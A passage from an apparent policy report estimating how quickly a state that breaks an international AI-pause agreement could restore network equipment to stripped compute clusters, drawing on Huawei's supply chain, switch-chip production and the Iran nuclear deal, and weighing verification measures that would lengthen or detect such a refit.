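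### Which parts are Chinese

The accelerator is the least Chinese part of the early systems. Huawei designs it, but Patel and colleagues report that TSMC made the vast majority of Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Huawei obtained about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo, despite the restrictions. It also stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million accelerators. However, a government refitting a stripped cluster would already have its accelerators, so the origin of the network parts matters more here.

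| Part | Chinese supply | Remaining dependence on other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up switch chips | Huawei's own protocol and interconnect chips | The factory that makes them is not publicly known |
| Ethernet switches | Huawei sells its own 51.2-terabit models | The origin of the fastest switch chips is uncertain |
| Module assembly | China leads the world | Little |
| Signal processors | CloudMatrix modules do without them | Many other fast modules use American ones |
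| Driver and amplifier chips | Chinese factories make some transceiver chips | The share in Huawei's modules is unknown |
| Lasers | Huawei has invested in Chinese makers | The fastest lasers come mainly from the United States and Japan |

Huawei uses linear modules, which have no signal processors and leave the chips at each end of the link to clean up the signal. Slides by Dell show that these modules contain only simpler analogue chips, which drive the laser and amplify the incoming signal. The design saves power and avoids dependence on Marvell and Broadcom, and Huawei has the advantage of designing the chips at both ends.

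Lasers are harder to avoid, and Huawei has prepared by investing in suppliers through its Hubble fund. *Huawei Hubble builds China's InP optical chip stack* (Li, 2026) reports that since 2019 the fund has backed Chinese makers of lasers, optical components and chips for data transmission. By November 2026 it had minority stakes in 22 companies in this supply chain, according to *Huawei's Hubble builds AI optics supply chain through minority stakes* (DIGITIMES, 2026). These stakes are not evidence of how many lasers the companies can make or how fast the lasers are. Chinese makers are more likely to be able to supply lasers for 400-gigabit modules than for the newest modules, because a 400-gigabit module usually has four lanes at 100 gigabits each and the newest modules have lanes twice as fast.

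Chinese production of the silicon parts is growing too. In August 2026 CFi.CN's *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产 AI算力产业链爆发在即* (2026) listed transceiver chips among the products that raised quarterly revenue by 36% year-on-year at SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026) reports that XPHOR, a silicon photonics firm in Shanghai, is raising 2.43 billion yuan, partly to expand capacity. But more silicon capacity would not make up for a shortage of lasers.

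Huawei has a large supply of optical modules and switch chips, wherever their components come from. Xu said in September 2025 that Huawei had deployed more than 300 of the systems. A year later the figure was over 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all of them are full-sized, they contain 6.9 million optical modules and 448,000 switch chips. The switch chips are much slower than those in the H100 design. A second-layer chip has 48 ports that each run at 200 gigabits a second, for a total of nearly 10 terabits a second, about a fifth of the capacity of a 51.2-terabit chip. Even so, the second-layer chips in 1,000 systems have more than five times the total capacity of the 3,840 switches in the H100 design.

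### Larger systems

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950, went into commercial use in 2026. Xu had announced a version with up to 8,192 accelerators in 2025, but the one Huawei exhibited in Shanghai in July 2026 had 1,024, in 16 cabinets of 64, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026). Electrical connections link the accelerators within a cabinet, and fibre links the cabinets. If inspectors removed all the optical parts, the remaining groups would each have 64 accelerators, about as many as an Nvidia rack, compared with eight in the CloudMatrix 384.

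TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei planned to rent out Ascend 950 clusters in China from 30 September and in other countries from 30 November. Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) gives the largest size so far as 1,024 chips and the size of the next system, the Atlas 960E, as 4,096. The Atlas 960E is well below the 15,488 that Xu had announced for the Ascend 960 generation, but Huawei now plans to release the first of that generation's chips in early 2027 instead of late that year.

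The Atlas 960E uses near-packaged optics, which convert the electrical signal to light a few centimetres from the accelerator instead of in a pluggable module at the edge of the server. Huawei (2026) says that 5,500 of its Hi-ONE optical engines replace 48,000 modules at 800 gigabits a second, or almost 12 modules per accelerator. TechNode gives 40,000, but Huawei's figure is closer to the engines' combined capacity. Each engine carries 7.2 terabits a second, so 5,500 of them have the capacity of 49,500 modules. The engines also save over 550 kilowatts.

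Each Hi-ONE has a built-in light source and 36 channels at 200 gigabits per second, according to Telecompaper's *Huawei debuts 3.2 Tbps and 7.2 Tbps near-packaged optical transceivers*. Huawei (2026) says the engine is based on its own technology and that no other company mass-produced one of this kind earlier. If the lasers are Chinese too, China has come close to the fastest foreign optics. If Huawei buys them abroad, a ban would affect its newest systems before the older 400-gigabit ones.

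Near-packaged optics would make an agreement harder to design. Inspectors can unplug a pluggable module in seconds, but they would have to open the servers to reach an optical engine beside the accelerator. They might leave these engines in place to let the system keep serving large models, but a connected group of 4,096 accelerators is powerful enough to train one. The Atlas 960E performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, about the same as 4,096 H100s. If it trained as efficiently as the H100s, a single system could repeat the Llama 3.1 405B training run in about nine months without any scale-out network. It would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in about a week.

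### Chinese switch chips

The scale-out network is easier to replace because Huawei's systems can use ordinary Ethernet switches. Xu says UnifiedBus can run over Ethernet, which lets customers keep their existing switches and takes fewer switches and modules than RoCE. Huawei also makes suitable switches, including one with 128 ports at 400 gigabits that it announced in March 2026, according to AAP's *Huawei Unveils the Upgraded Xinghe AI Fabric 2.0 Solution*. The H100 design assumes switches of this size, so 3,840 of Huawei's could replace that design's network port for port.

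Centec, based in Suzhou, is the leading independent Chinese maker of Ethernet switch chips. CFi.CN's *盛科通信高端交换芯片放量 国产替代加速兑现* (October 2026) reported that customers had started using Centec's 12.8- and 25.6-terabit chips and that the company had shown a 51.2-terabit one. Centec's revenue from switch chips rose 52% year on year to 560 million yuan in the first half of 2026. That figure includes sales of much slower chips. *以太网交换芯片国产替代先锋，Scaleup超节点需求正在爆发* (张, 2026) describes a range that starts at 100 gigabits a second.

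Centec has been under American restrictions since BIS added it to the Entity List in March 2023. Centec Communications' *盛科通信向特定对象发行股票证券募集说明书（申报稿）* (2026), a share-issue prospectus, warns that few other companies can provide what some of its suppliers offer, and that changing suppliers adds to its costs. Despite the listing, Centec's revenue grew from 1.04 billion yuan in 2023 to 1.15 billion in 2025, and reached 1.14 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone, although the company lost money every year from 2023 to 2025. It hopes to raise up to 4.8 billion yuan, about two-thirds of it for the next generation of fast switch chips. Centec acknowledges in the prospectus that foreign companies still dominate the top of the market.

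Manufacturing is the other possible bottleneck. Of Broadcom's switch chips, the 25.6-terabit one uses a 7-nanometre process, which SMIC also has, while the 51.2-terabit one uses a 5-nanometre process. As calculated earlier, 5,120 switches of the 25.6-terabit class can connect 65,536 accelerators at full bandwidth. If a wafer holds 60 such chips and four out of five are faulty, SMIC would need about 430 wafers. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced production lines to reach nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, so one cluster would take less than 1% of a month's capacity. China could therefore tolerate very poor yields for a single cluster, as long as it had a finished chip design and SMIC's American, Dutch and Japanese machines kept running.

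### Refitting a cluster without imports

Suppose inspectors removed the scale-out network from 256 CloudMatrix 384 systems. These contain 98,304 accelerators, the same number as the H100 example, with a little over three-quarters of its computing speed. If other countries stopped all exports when China broke the agreement, China would need 393,216 domestic 400-gigabit modules, as well as either large chassis switches or smaller ones. BestHub describes a two-layer network with 768-port Huawei chassis, and 384 of these would be enough.

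Huawei's recent deliveries suggest roughly how quickly the modules could arrive. Between September 2025 and September 2026 it deployed about 700 systems, which would have needed 4.8 million modules, or about 13,000 a day. If Huawei stopped building new systems and sent all its modules to the stripped cluster, the cluster would have enough in 30 days. Other Chinese makers could shorten this considerably by diverting exports, if they had the necessary foreign chips and lasers in stock.

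The switches are harder to estimate, because Huawei doesn't publish how many of its fastest models it makes. If it had finished switches in stock or could take them from other data centres, they might arrive within a few weeks. If SMIC had to start from blank wafers, the earlier five-month estimate for switches in general would be optimistic, since low yields and unfamiliar designs can cause further delays.

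The CloudMatrix systems also contain modules that inspectors would have left behind and that China might be able to reuse. Each of the seven groups of second-layer switch chips has 768 modules. Removing the modules from two groups would free 1,536 per system, exactly as many as its scale-out network needs, but would reduce its scale-up bandwidth by two-sevenths. This would work only if the modules were interchangeable. Linear modules depend heavily on the chips at both ends of a link, so one from a UnifiedBus link might fail in an Ethernet switch. If they did work, China would need only switches, and withholding modules would achieve very little.

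Inspectors could prevent this by removing the scale-up modules too. The government would then have to replace nearly 1.8 million modules, which would take more than four months at Huawei's recent rate. But removing them would make the system much less useful for serving models. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes how the system can spread a mixture-of-experts model over 320 accelerator dies, with one expert on each. Since each Ascend 910C has two dies, that takes 160 accelerators, far more than the eight that would remain connected.

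The Atlas 960E would need even fewer parts than this. Twenty-four of these systems contain 98,304 accelerators. Joining them by the method used earlier for twelve separate data centres would take roughly 1,200 modules at 800 gigabits each for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. China could collect that many in a day or two. A larger model would need more, but still only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of modules in a full scale-out network.

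China could also use domestic network parts in Nvidia clusters, and it may have more such clusters since January 2026, when the United States began to consider licences for H200 sales case by case. H100s and H200s usually have 400-gigabit connections, so Huawei's switches need not slow them down, although engineers would have to tune an unfamiliar combination of equipment. A Blackwell cluster with 800-gigabit connections might have to run at half its bandwidth if China could not make enough of the faster modules. Depending on the model, that would reduce training speed by anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

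Tang and Tran cite an estimate that Chinese factories would make fewer than half a million accelerators comparable to the H200 in 2026, so an import ban would limit how many new clusters China could build even if it had all the network parts it wanted. A stripped cluster already has its accelerators, so China's network industry, built partly to make up for a shortage of good accelerators, would have to supply only the missing network links.

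## How much time separation would buy

The clusters and companies examined so far took very different lengths of time to get a working network. xAI, which had its parts on order, began training 19 days after its first rack arrived in Memphis. ZTE had money but no permission to buy. It stopped its main operations within 24 days of the American ban and was cut off for 89 days. Huawei had to design what it could not import, and took about six years from the start of research on its own interconnect to the first deliveries. How long a government would be delayed therefore depends mostly on what it owns or can take when it breaks the agreement.

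### The formula and its inputs

For a cluster whose network equipment sits in a depot,

added delay = min(retrieval time, substitution time) + installation time,

where min means the shorter of the two. The delay runs from the decision to break the agreement, and a cluster that inspectors had left intact would have a delay of zero. The government needs both modules and switches and can look for each in several places at once, so its substitution time is the wait for whichever part arrives last. If it bought a complete set in advance, the substitution time is zero. Its delay is then the installation time alone.

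These estimates are for the cluster of 98,304 H100s, with 3,840 switches and 344,064 modules. Installation takes about two weeks at best, three weeks in the central case, and seven weeks if technicians have to replace the fibre. The two-week figure allows five days for fitting the parts and six for repairing faulty links. All three figures come from the earlier calculation for a crew of 500, which used assumed times for each task.

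The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows that estimates of this kind can be badly wrong. Under the deal, Iran took down about 10,400 of the 15,420 older centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its Natanz plant. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* argues that putting stored machines back would take a long time, because Iran had never installed more than about 6,000 in a year. At that rate, reinstalling 10,400 would take about 21 months. Iran's nuclear chief said Iran could do it in 45 days. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found this plausible in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*. Iran still had the piping, cooling systems and electronics, and its engineers had done the work before.

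The two estimates differ by a factor of 14, although both authors knew the Iranian programme well. Network crews might have the same advantages as Iran's engineers if the fibre stayed in place and the staff who built the cluster still worked there. Iran also kept the dismantled machines at Natanz, so retrieving them took almost no time and installation caused nearly all of the delay.

### Five ways to replace the parts

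The table gives all figures in weeks and assumes a guarded depot abroad that could hold out for a year, so retrieval takes 52 weeks. Each total is the first term of the formula plus the installation time. S marks a published figure, A an assumption, and D a figure derived from published ones, sometimes with an assumed rate or share. All installation times and totals are D.

| Source of the parts | Low | Central | High |
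|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks bought in advance | 0 (A) + 2 = 2 | 0 (A) + 3 = 3 | 0 (A) + 7 = 7 |
| Diversion from ordinary data centres | 1 (A) + 2 = 3 | 2 (A) + 3 = 5 | 6 (A) + 7 = 13 |
| A commandeered domestic industry | 1 (A) + 2 = 3 | 4 (D) + 3 = 7 | 22 (D) + 7 = 29 |
| Open-market orders at 2026 lead times | 13 (S) + 2 = 15 | 26 (D) + 3 = 29 | 52 (S) + 7 = 59 |
| Domestic production under an embargo | 4 (D) + 2 = 6 | 22 (D) + 3 = 25 | 52 (A) + 7 = 59 |

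Stocks of transceivers and switches cost little compared with the cluster, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let members buy them from one another without approval. Even a partial stock helps if it contains the part that takes longer to make. A government that had stored only switches would have to wait only for transceiver modules, which factories make much faster.

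Diversion does not require buying any switches. The earlier estimate of one to three weeks assumed good access to many modern data centres, so the high estimate here doubles the upper end to six weeks for a country with fewer of them. Most of the modules for the switches would come with them. The government would still need 98,304 modules for the network cards, which a quarter of InnoLight's deliveries to American customers would supply in about six days.

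A commandeered industry is slower because the government has to wait for production. The central value is based on the assumption that the government obtains a third of the world's output of suitable switches. At the midpoint of the two output estimates, 27,000 and 50,000 a quarter, that share comes to 3,840 switches in 27 days. The low value applies if enough finished switches are already in warehouses, and the high value applies if manufacturers have to start from blank wafers.

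For open-market orders, the low value is three months and the central value is six, which are the bottom and midpoint of the range that Lerner and Aragon expect for general-purpose switches. The high value is the longest lead time that Converge Digest reports for Arista's components. A new customer might wait even longer for modules, because large buyers have reserved so much of the supply.

The embargo figures describe China, the only country under American restrictions with a large network industry of its own. Judging by its recent deliveries, Huawei could supply enough modules in 30 days, and the central case adds the five months needed to make switches from blank wafers. Even then, China would get its parts sooner than an ordinary buyer, because its factories could fill the cluster's orders first. A country without its own switch chips might need two years or more to develop them, though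 this is an assumption. It would do better to spend a year trying to recover the sealed equipment, so the high value is capped at 52 weeks.

However, an embargo would not stop a government with thousands of suitable switches in its own data centres from diverting them. The central estimate of the delay for the United States is therefore five to seven weeks. China could get close to that if its data centres contain enough suitable switches. Only a country with one large cluster and few other modern data centres would face a delay of half a year or more.

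The depot's location matters mainly for that last group. If the equipment were on the government's own territory and officials could seize it within a week (another assumption), the central delay would be four weeks at most. A lawful exit could also shorten the wait. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice of withdrawal. If the depot returned the equipment when the notice period ended, a working cluster would take about 20 weeks, less than the central case for open-market orders. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty avoids this by requiring 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

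### What a few weeks are worth

A 60-day training run would follow the refit, so a five-week delay would lengthen the time to a finished model from about nine weeks to 14. That is noticeable but small compared with the lead of US models over China's, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts at around seven months.

Some advocates of a pause want far more time. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, proposes setting the limits of a pause so that a skilled team with ample resources would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The target is set high so that the true figure is still at least a year if the estimate proves too optimistic. That time includes research and training as well as construction. Separation would contribute five to seven weeks in the American case, or 10% to 13% of the one-year minimum.

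One advantage of the delay over limits on computing power is that refitting a network would not get faster just because accelerators did. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which countries continue to acquire computing power. The more they have, the sooner a country that resumes development can reach the frozen frontier, and the less time others have to respond. In one of the paper's examples, the agreement remains sustainable for 18.9 months. If new chips halved a 60-day run to 30 days, the refit would still take five weeks, and its share of the total time would grow from 37% to 54%.

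### One cluster or a whole fleet

The delay is much longer for a government that wants to restore all its clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, with 1.12 million attributed to China. The table applies the H100 design to one cluster, a fleet of China's size and a hypothetical fleet of 10 million chips. The totals are only a rough guide, because real fleets contain many kinds of chip and some of those chips are in clusters too small to be stripped under an agreement.

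| | One cluster | Fleet the size of China's | Very large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 98,304 (A) | 1.12 million (S) | 10 million (A) |
| Modules (D) | 344,064 | 3.9 million | 35 million |
| Days of world module output (D) | 1.5 | 18 | 158 |
| Switches (D) | 3,840 | 43,750 | 390,625 |
| Days of world switch output (D) | 7–13 | 79–146 | 703–1,302 |

With a third of world switch output, a government could equip its first cluster in four weeks but would need about ten months for a fleet of China's size. Equipping the largest fleet would take roughly two to three and a half years, even if its owner received every suitable switch in the world. Separation could therefore slow a country's AI industry for a long time.

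But breaking out needs only the first cluster. At 40% of peak speed, 98,304 H100s perform about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would take seven hours to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations and 11 days to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B. The other accelerators could keep serving existing models, including to the researchers working on the new one.

One cluster may not be enough to match the best models of 2026. A run of 10²⁷ operations, 26 times as many as Llama's, would take this cluster almost ten months. xAI's Memphis site has about seven times as many accelerators, and stripping it would create demand for roughly seven times as many parts. The government could begin with a single cluster and connect more during the run, if its training software could add them. It could also start before the first network was complete. Two islands of 8,192 GPUs need 384 switches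 below the top layer, and a third of world output would supply those in under three days.

The fleet matters more after the breakout. A government that had one large cluster while its rivals restored ten would soon lose its advantage, which might discourage it from breaking the agreement. This deterrent works only if the rivals can restore their clusters quickly, which conflicts with the aim of making every refit as slow as possible.

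### Supply after a halt

AI spending is the main cause of the long waits of 2026, and Cignal AI also attributes the record shipments of optical modules to it. Cignal AI's *Datacom optical component revenue surpasses 19b in 2025* (2026) forecasts no slowdown in demand for 800-gigabit modules through 2027. A halt to frontier training would undermine both that forecast and the open-market row of the table.

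Suppose a switch maker has a nine-month backlog when the agreement takes effect. If AI customers cancel half of it, the wait immediately drops from 39 weeks to about 20. If new orders then arrive at half the rate of production, the wait shortens by half a week every week and reaches six weeks about half a year later. A government placing an ordinary order at that point would have a refitted cluster in nine weeks, compared with 29 in the table. All these inputs are assumptions. Demand for equipment to serve models might replace some of the lost orders, in which case the wait would shorten more slowly.

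The months just after signing may be the easiest time to build up a stock. Makers would still receive parts under contracts they could not cancel, and Arista alone had $9.4 billion of such purchases due within a year. Cooney reports that Arista raised its forecast of annual growth to 40% in August, and Telecompaper puts its third-quarter revenue at $3.7 billion, up 58.5% from a year earlier. Customers would also have modules and switches on the way for data centres they no longer planned to finish. An agreement that ignored deliveries already under way could leave thousands of suitable switches in warehouses.

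If the halt lasted for years, manufacturers would close production lines and lose trained staff. Even a severe contraction would do little to delay the supply of modules for a single cluster. Cignal AI's figures imply that the industry shipped about 23 million fast modules in 2024, enough for one cluster every five or six days. At a tenth of its early 2026 size, the industry would still make a full set in 16 days. A contraction would delay switches more. At a tenth of recent output, making 3,840 of them would take 10 to 18 weeks, assuming that the government received every one.

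A long halt would gradually make large-scale breakout harder, because lost supply capacity would take time to rebuild. This effect might be limited, however, because companies would still replace ageing equipment in ordinary data centres, and networks for serving models increasingly use the same fast switches. An agreement designed to keep AI services running would therefore also keep part of the supply industry in business.

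### Ways to lengthen the delay

Installation accounts for three of the five weeks in the diversion case, so the simplest way to gain time is to remove more than the modules and switches. The Iran deal did this at the underground Fordow plant. Its *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), required Iran to remove pipework, electrical cabling, control cabinets and the blocks on which the centrifuges stood. If inspectors also removed a cluster's fibre, installation would take about seven weeks instead of three. A larger crew could cut much of that delay, since running the new fibre would take 500 technicians a month but 1,500 only ten days. Every owner would also have to do this work if the parties ever agreed to resume training.

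Another option is to make governments declare their stocks. Iran's surplus centrifuges stayed under continuous IAEA monitoring, and Iran had to use them as spares. Iran could resume making the main type only when the stock fell to 500. Brookings defends storing the machines rather than destroying them, arguing that Iran would otherwise have demanded a production line for spares, which would have made illicit work harder to spot. This argument is weaker for network equipment, because the factories would stay open for other customers whatever happened to the sealed parts.

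A declaration would also have to cover some 100,000 organisations with data-centre switches, many of which keep spares. Even a perfect count would add only two weeks to the delay for a government that could turn to diversion. It would eliminate the stock route, which has a central delay of three weeks, but leave diversion, which has a delay of five.

Monitoring production would address future stocks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections of chip factories to check that they make only authorised designs or no more than an agreed number of chips. Its proposals concern AI chips, but TSMC makes most of the fastest switch chips too. The Iran deal similarly put the production of rotors and bellows, two critical centrifuge components, under surveillance for 20 years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

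Switch chips suit this approach better than modules. A cluster needs only 3,840 of them, and few companies design them, whereas modules depend on lasers from many makers. But counting chips at the factory does not show who ends up with them. Inspectors would have to follow each finished switch to its buyer and keep checking that it stayed there. They would also be starting late, because companies have put about 160,000 to 300,000 suitable switches into service since early 2025.

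Licensing large orders would require less tracking. The Iran deal created a procurement channel through which seven countries, including Iran, reviewed proposed sales of sensitive goods. *The JCPOA Procurement Channel*, from the Vienna disarmament research centre VCDNP, describes a working group that decided by consensus within 20 working days, or 30 with an extension. It reports that in practice the procedure added about 50 days on average to national export licensing. A similar rule for switches could amount to an embargo on any government suspected of preparing to leave, which could otherwise buy them on the open market.

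The channel handled little trade, partly because banks were reluctant to finance Iranian purchases. In its first two and a half years it received 37 requests and approved 24, according to the Washington Institute, an American research group. If every order of 500 or more switches needed a licence (an assumed threshold), and customers bought all their fast switches in lots of that size, officials would receive between 54 and 100 applications a quarter, compared with fewer than four for Iran. A larger staff could handle that. The political objection is harder to answer, because requiring consensus would let China and the United States veto the expansion plans of each other's cloud companies. A licence also would not stop a government from taking switches made or installed on its own territory.

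The remaining possibility is to withhold something scarcer. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips and that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging. Controlling these would not help with an existing cluster, because its accelerators already include both. Lasers are also in short supply, but one cluster needs too few for the shortage to matter.

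Inspectors could store the accelerators instead of the transceivers and switches. A government would then have to replace them through a supply chain that an agreement would monitor closely anyway, which might take many months. But the owner could no longer use those chips to serve models, which was the reason for leaving them in place. Storing the network cards is a possible compromise in clusters where they are separate from the accelerators. Ordinary data centres mostly use 25- and 100-gigabit connections, so a government would find few suitable replacements there. But it might find some in smaller AI clusters, and the owner would also need the cards to serve large models that run across several servers.

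Scher and colleagues mention two measures that would do more than a depot full of replaceable parts. The United States and China could install kill switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters, or they could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, where the hosts could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. But a government would have to accept that another country could shut down services on which its economy relied, perhaps during an unrelated dispute. Sealed transceivers would require a much smaller concession, so they may be easier to negotiate.

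### Large orders as a warning

A delay gives other governments time to respond only if they know it has begun. The Washington Institute divides breakout time between detecting a violation and getting the violator to comply, and warns that administrative delays and disputes could take several months. A five-week refit could be over before the parties agreed that it had started, so it would be valuable to have evidence of the refit before the first technician arrived.

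In the 2026 market, a large order is weak evidence that the buyer is preparing for a breakout. The modules for one cluster make up less than 2% of a quarter's shipments, and the switches make up 8% to 14%. Microsoft and Meta each appear to buy enough equipment for about one such cluster's network every quarter from Arista alone, so treating orders of this size as breakout preparations would constantly raise false alarms.

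During a halt, the same order would stand out more. No company would have a permitted reason to build a new scale-out network for 98,304 accelerators, and most of the remaining demand would come from front-end networks, which now take just under a quarter of the fastest equipment. If that demand stayed constant, permitted quarterly purchases would total 6,000 to 12,000 switches, and a complete set for the cluster would increase them by roughly a third to two-thirds. If the industry shrank to a tenth of its present size, one set would equal 77% to 142% of quarterly production. Even so, a new data centre for serving models might explain a large purchase, so it would be sensible to ask the buyer for an explanation and inspect the site.

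The amount of warning depends on how the government gets its parts. Open-market orders at current lead times would come three months to a year before the equipment arrived, but the governments best able to break out don't need to place them. Diversion and commandeering would give two to four weeks' warning before the refit in the central cases, as data centres lost thousands of switches and cloud companies missed deliveries. A stock the government already owns gives no such warning, because the government may have bought it years earlier for what was then an ordinary reason.

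The refit would be hard to mistake for anything else. Brookings makes the same point about Iran, where inspectors would quickly notice thousands of centrifuges being reinstalled, and expelling the inspectors would itself raise the alarm. Inspectors at a stripped cluster would likewise see technicians carrying in switches, or would find themselves shut out. The other governments would then have two to seven weeks before the network was ready. That is too short for several months of deliberation, so they would need to decide in advance what counts as a violation and how each of them may respond. One obvious response is to refit their own clusters, which they could finish at about the same time as the violator if they had practised crews and stocks at hand.
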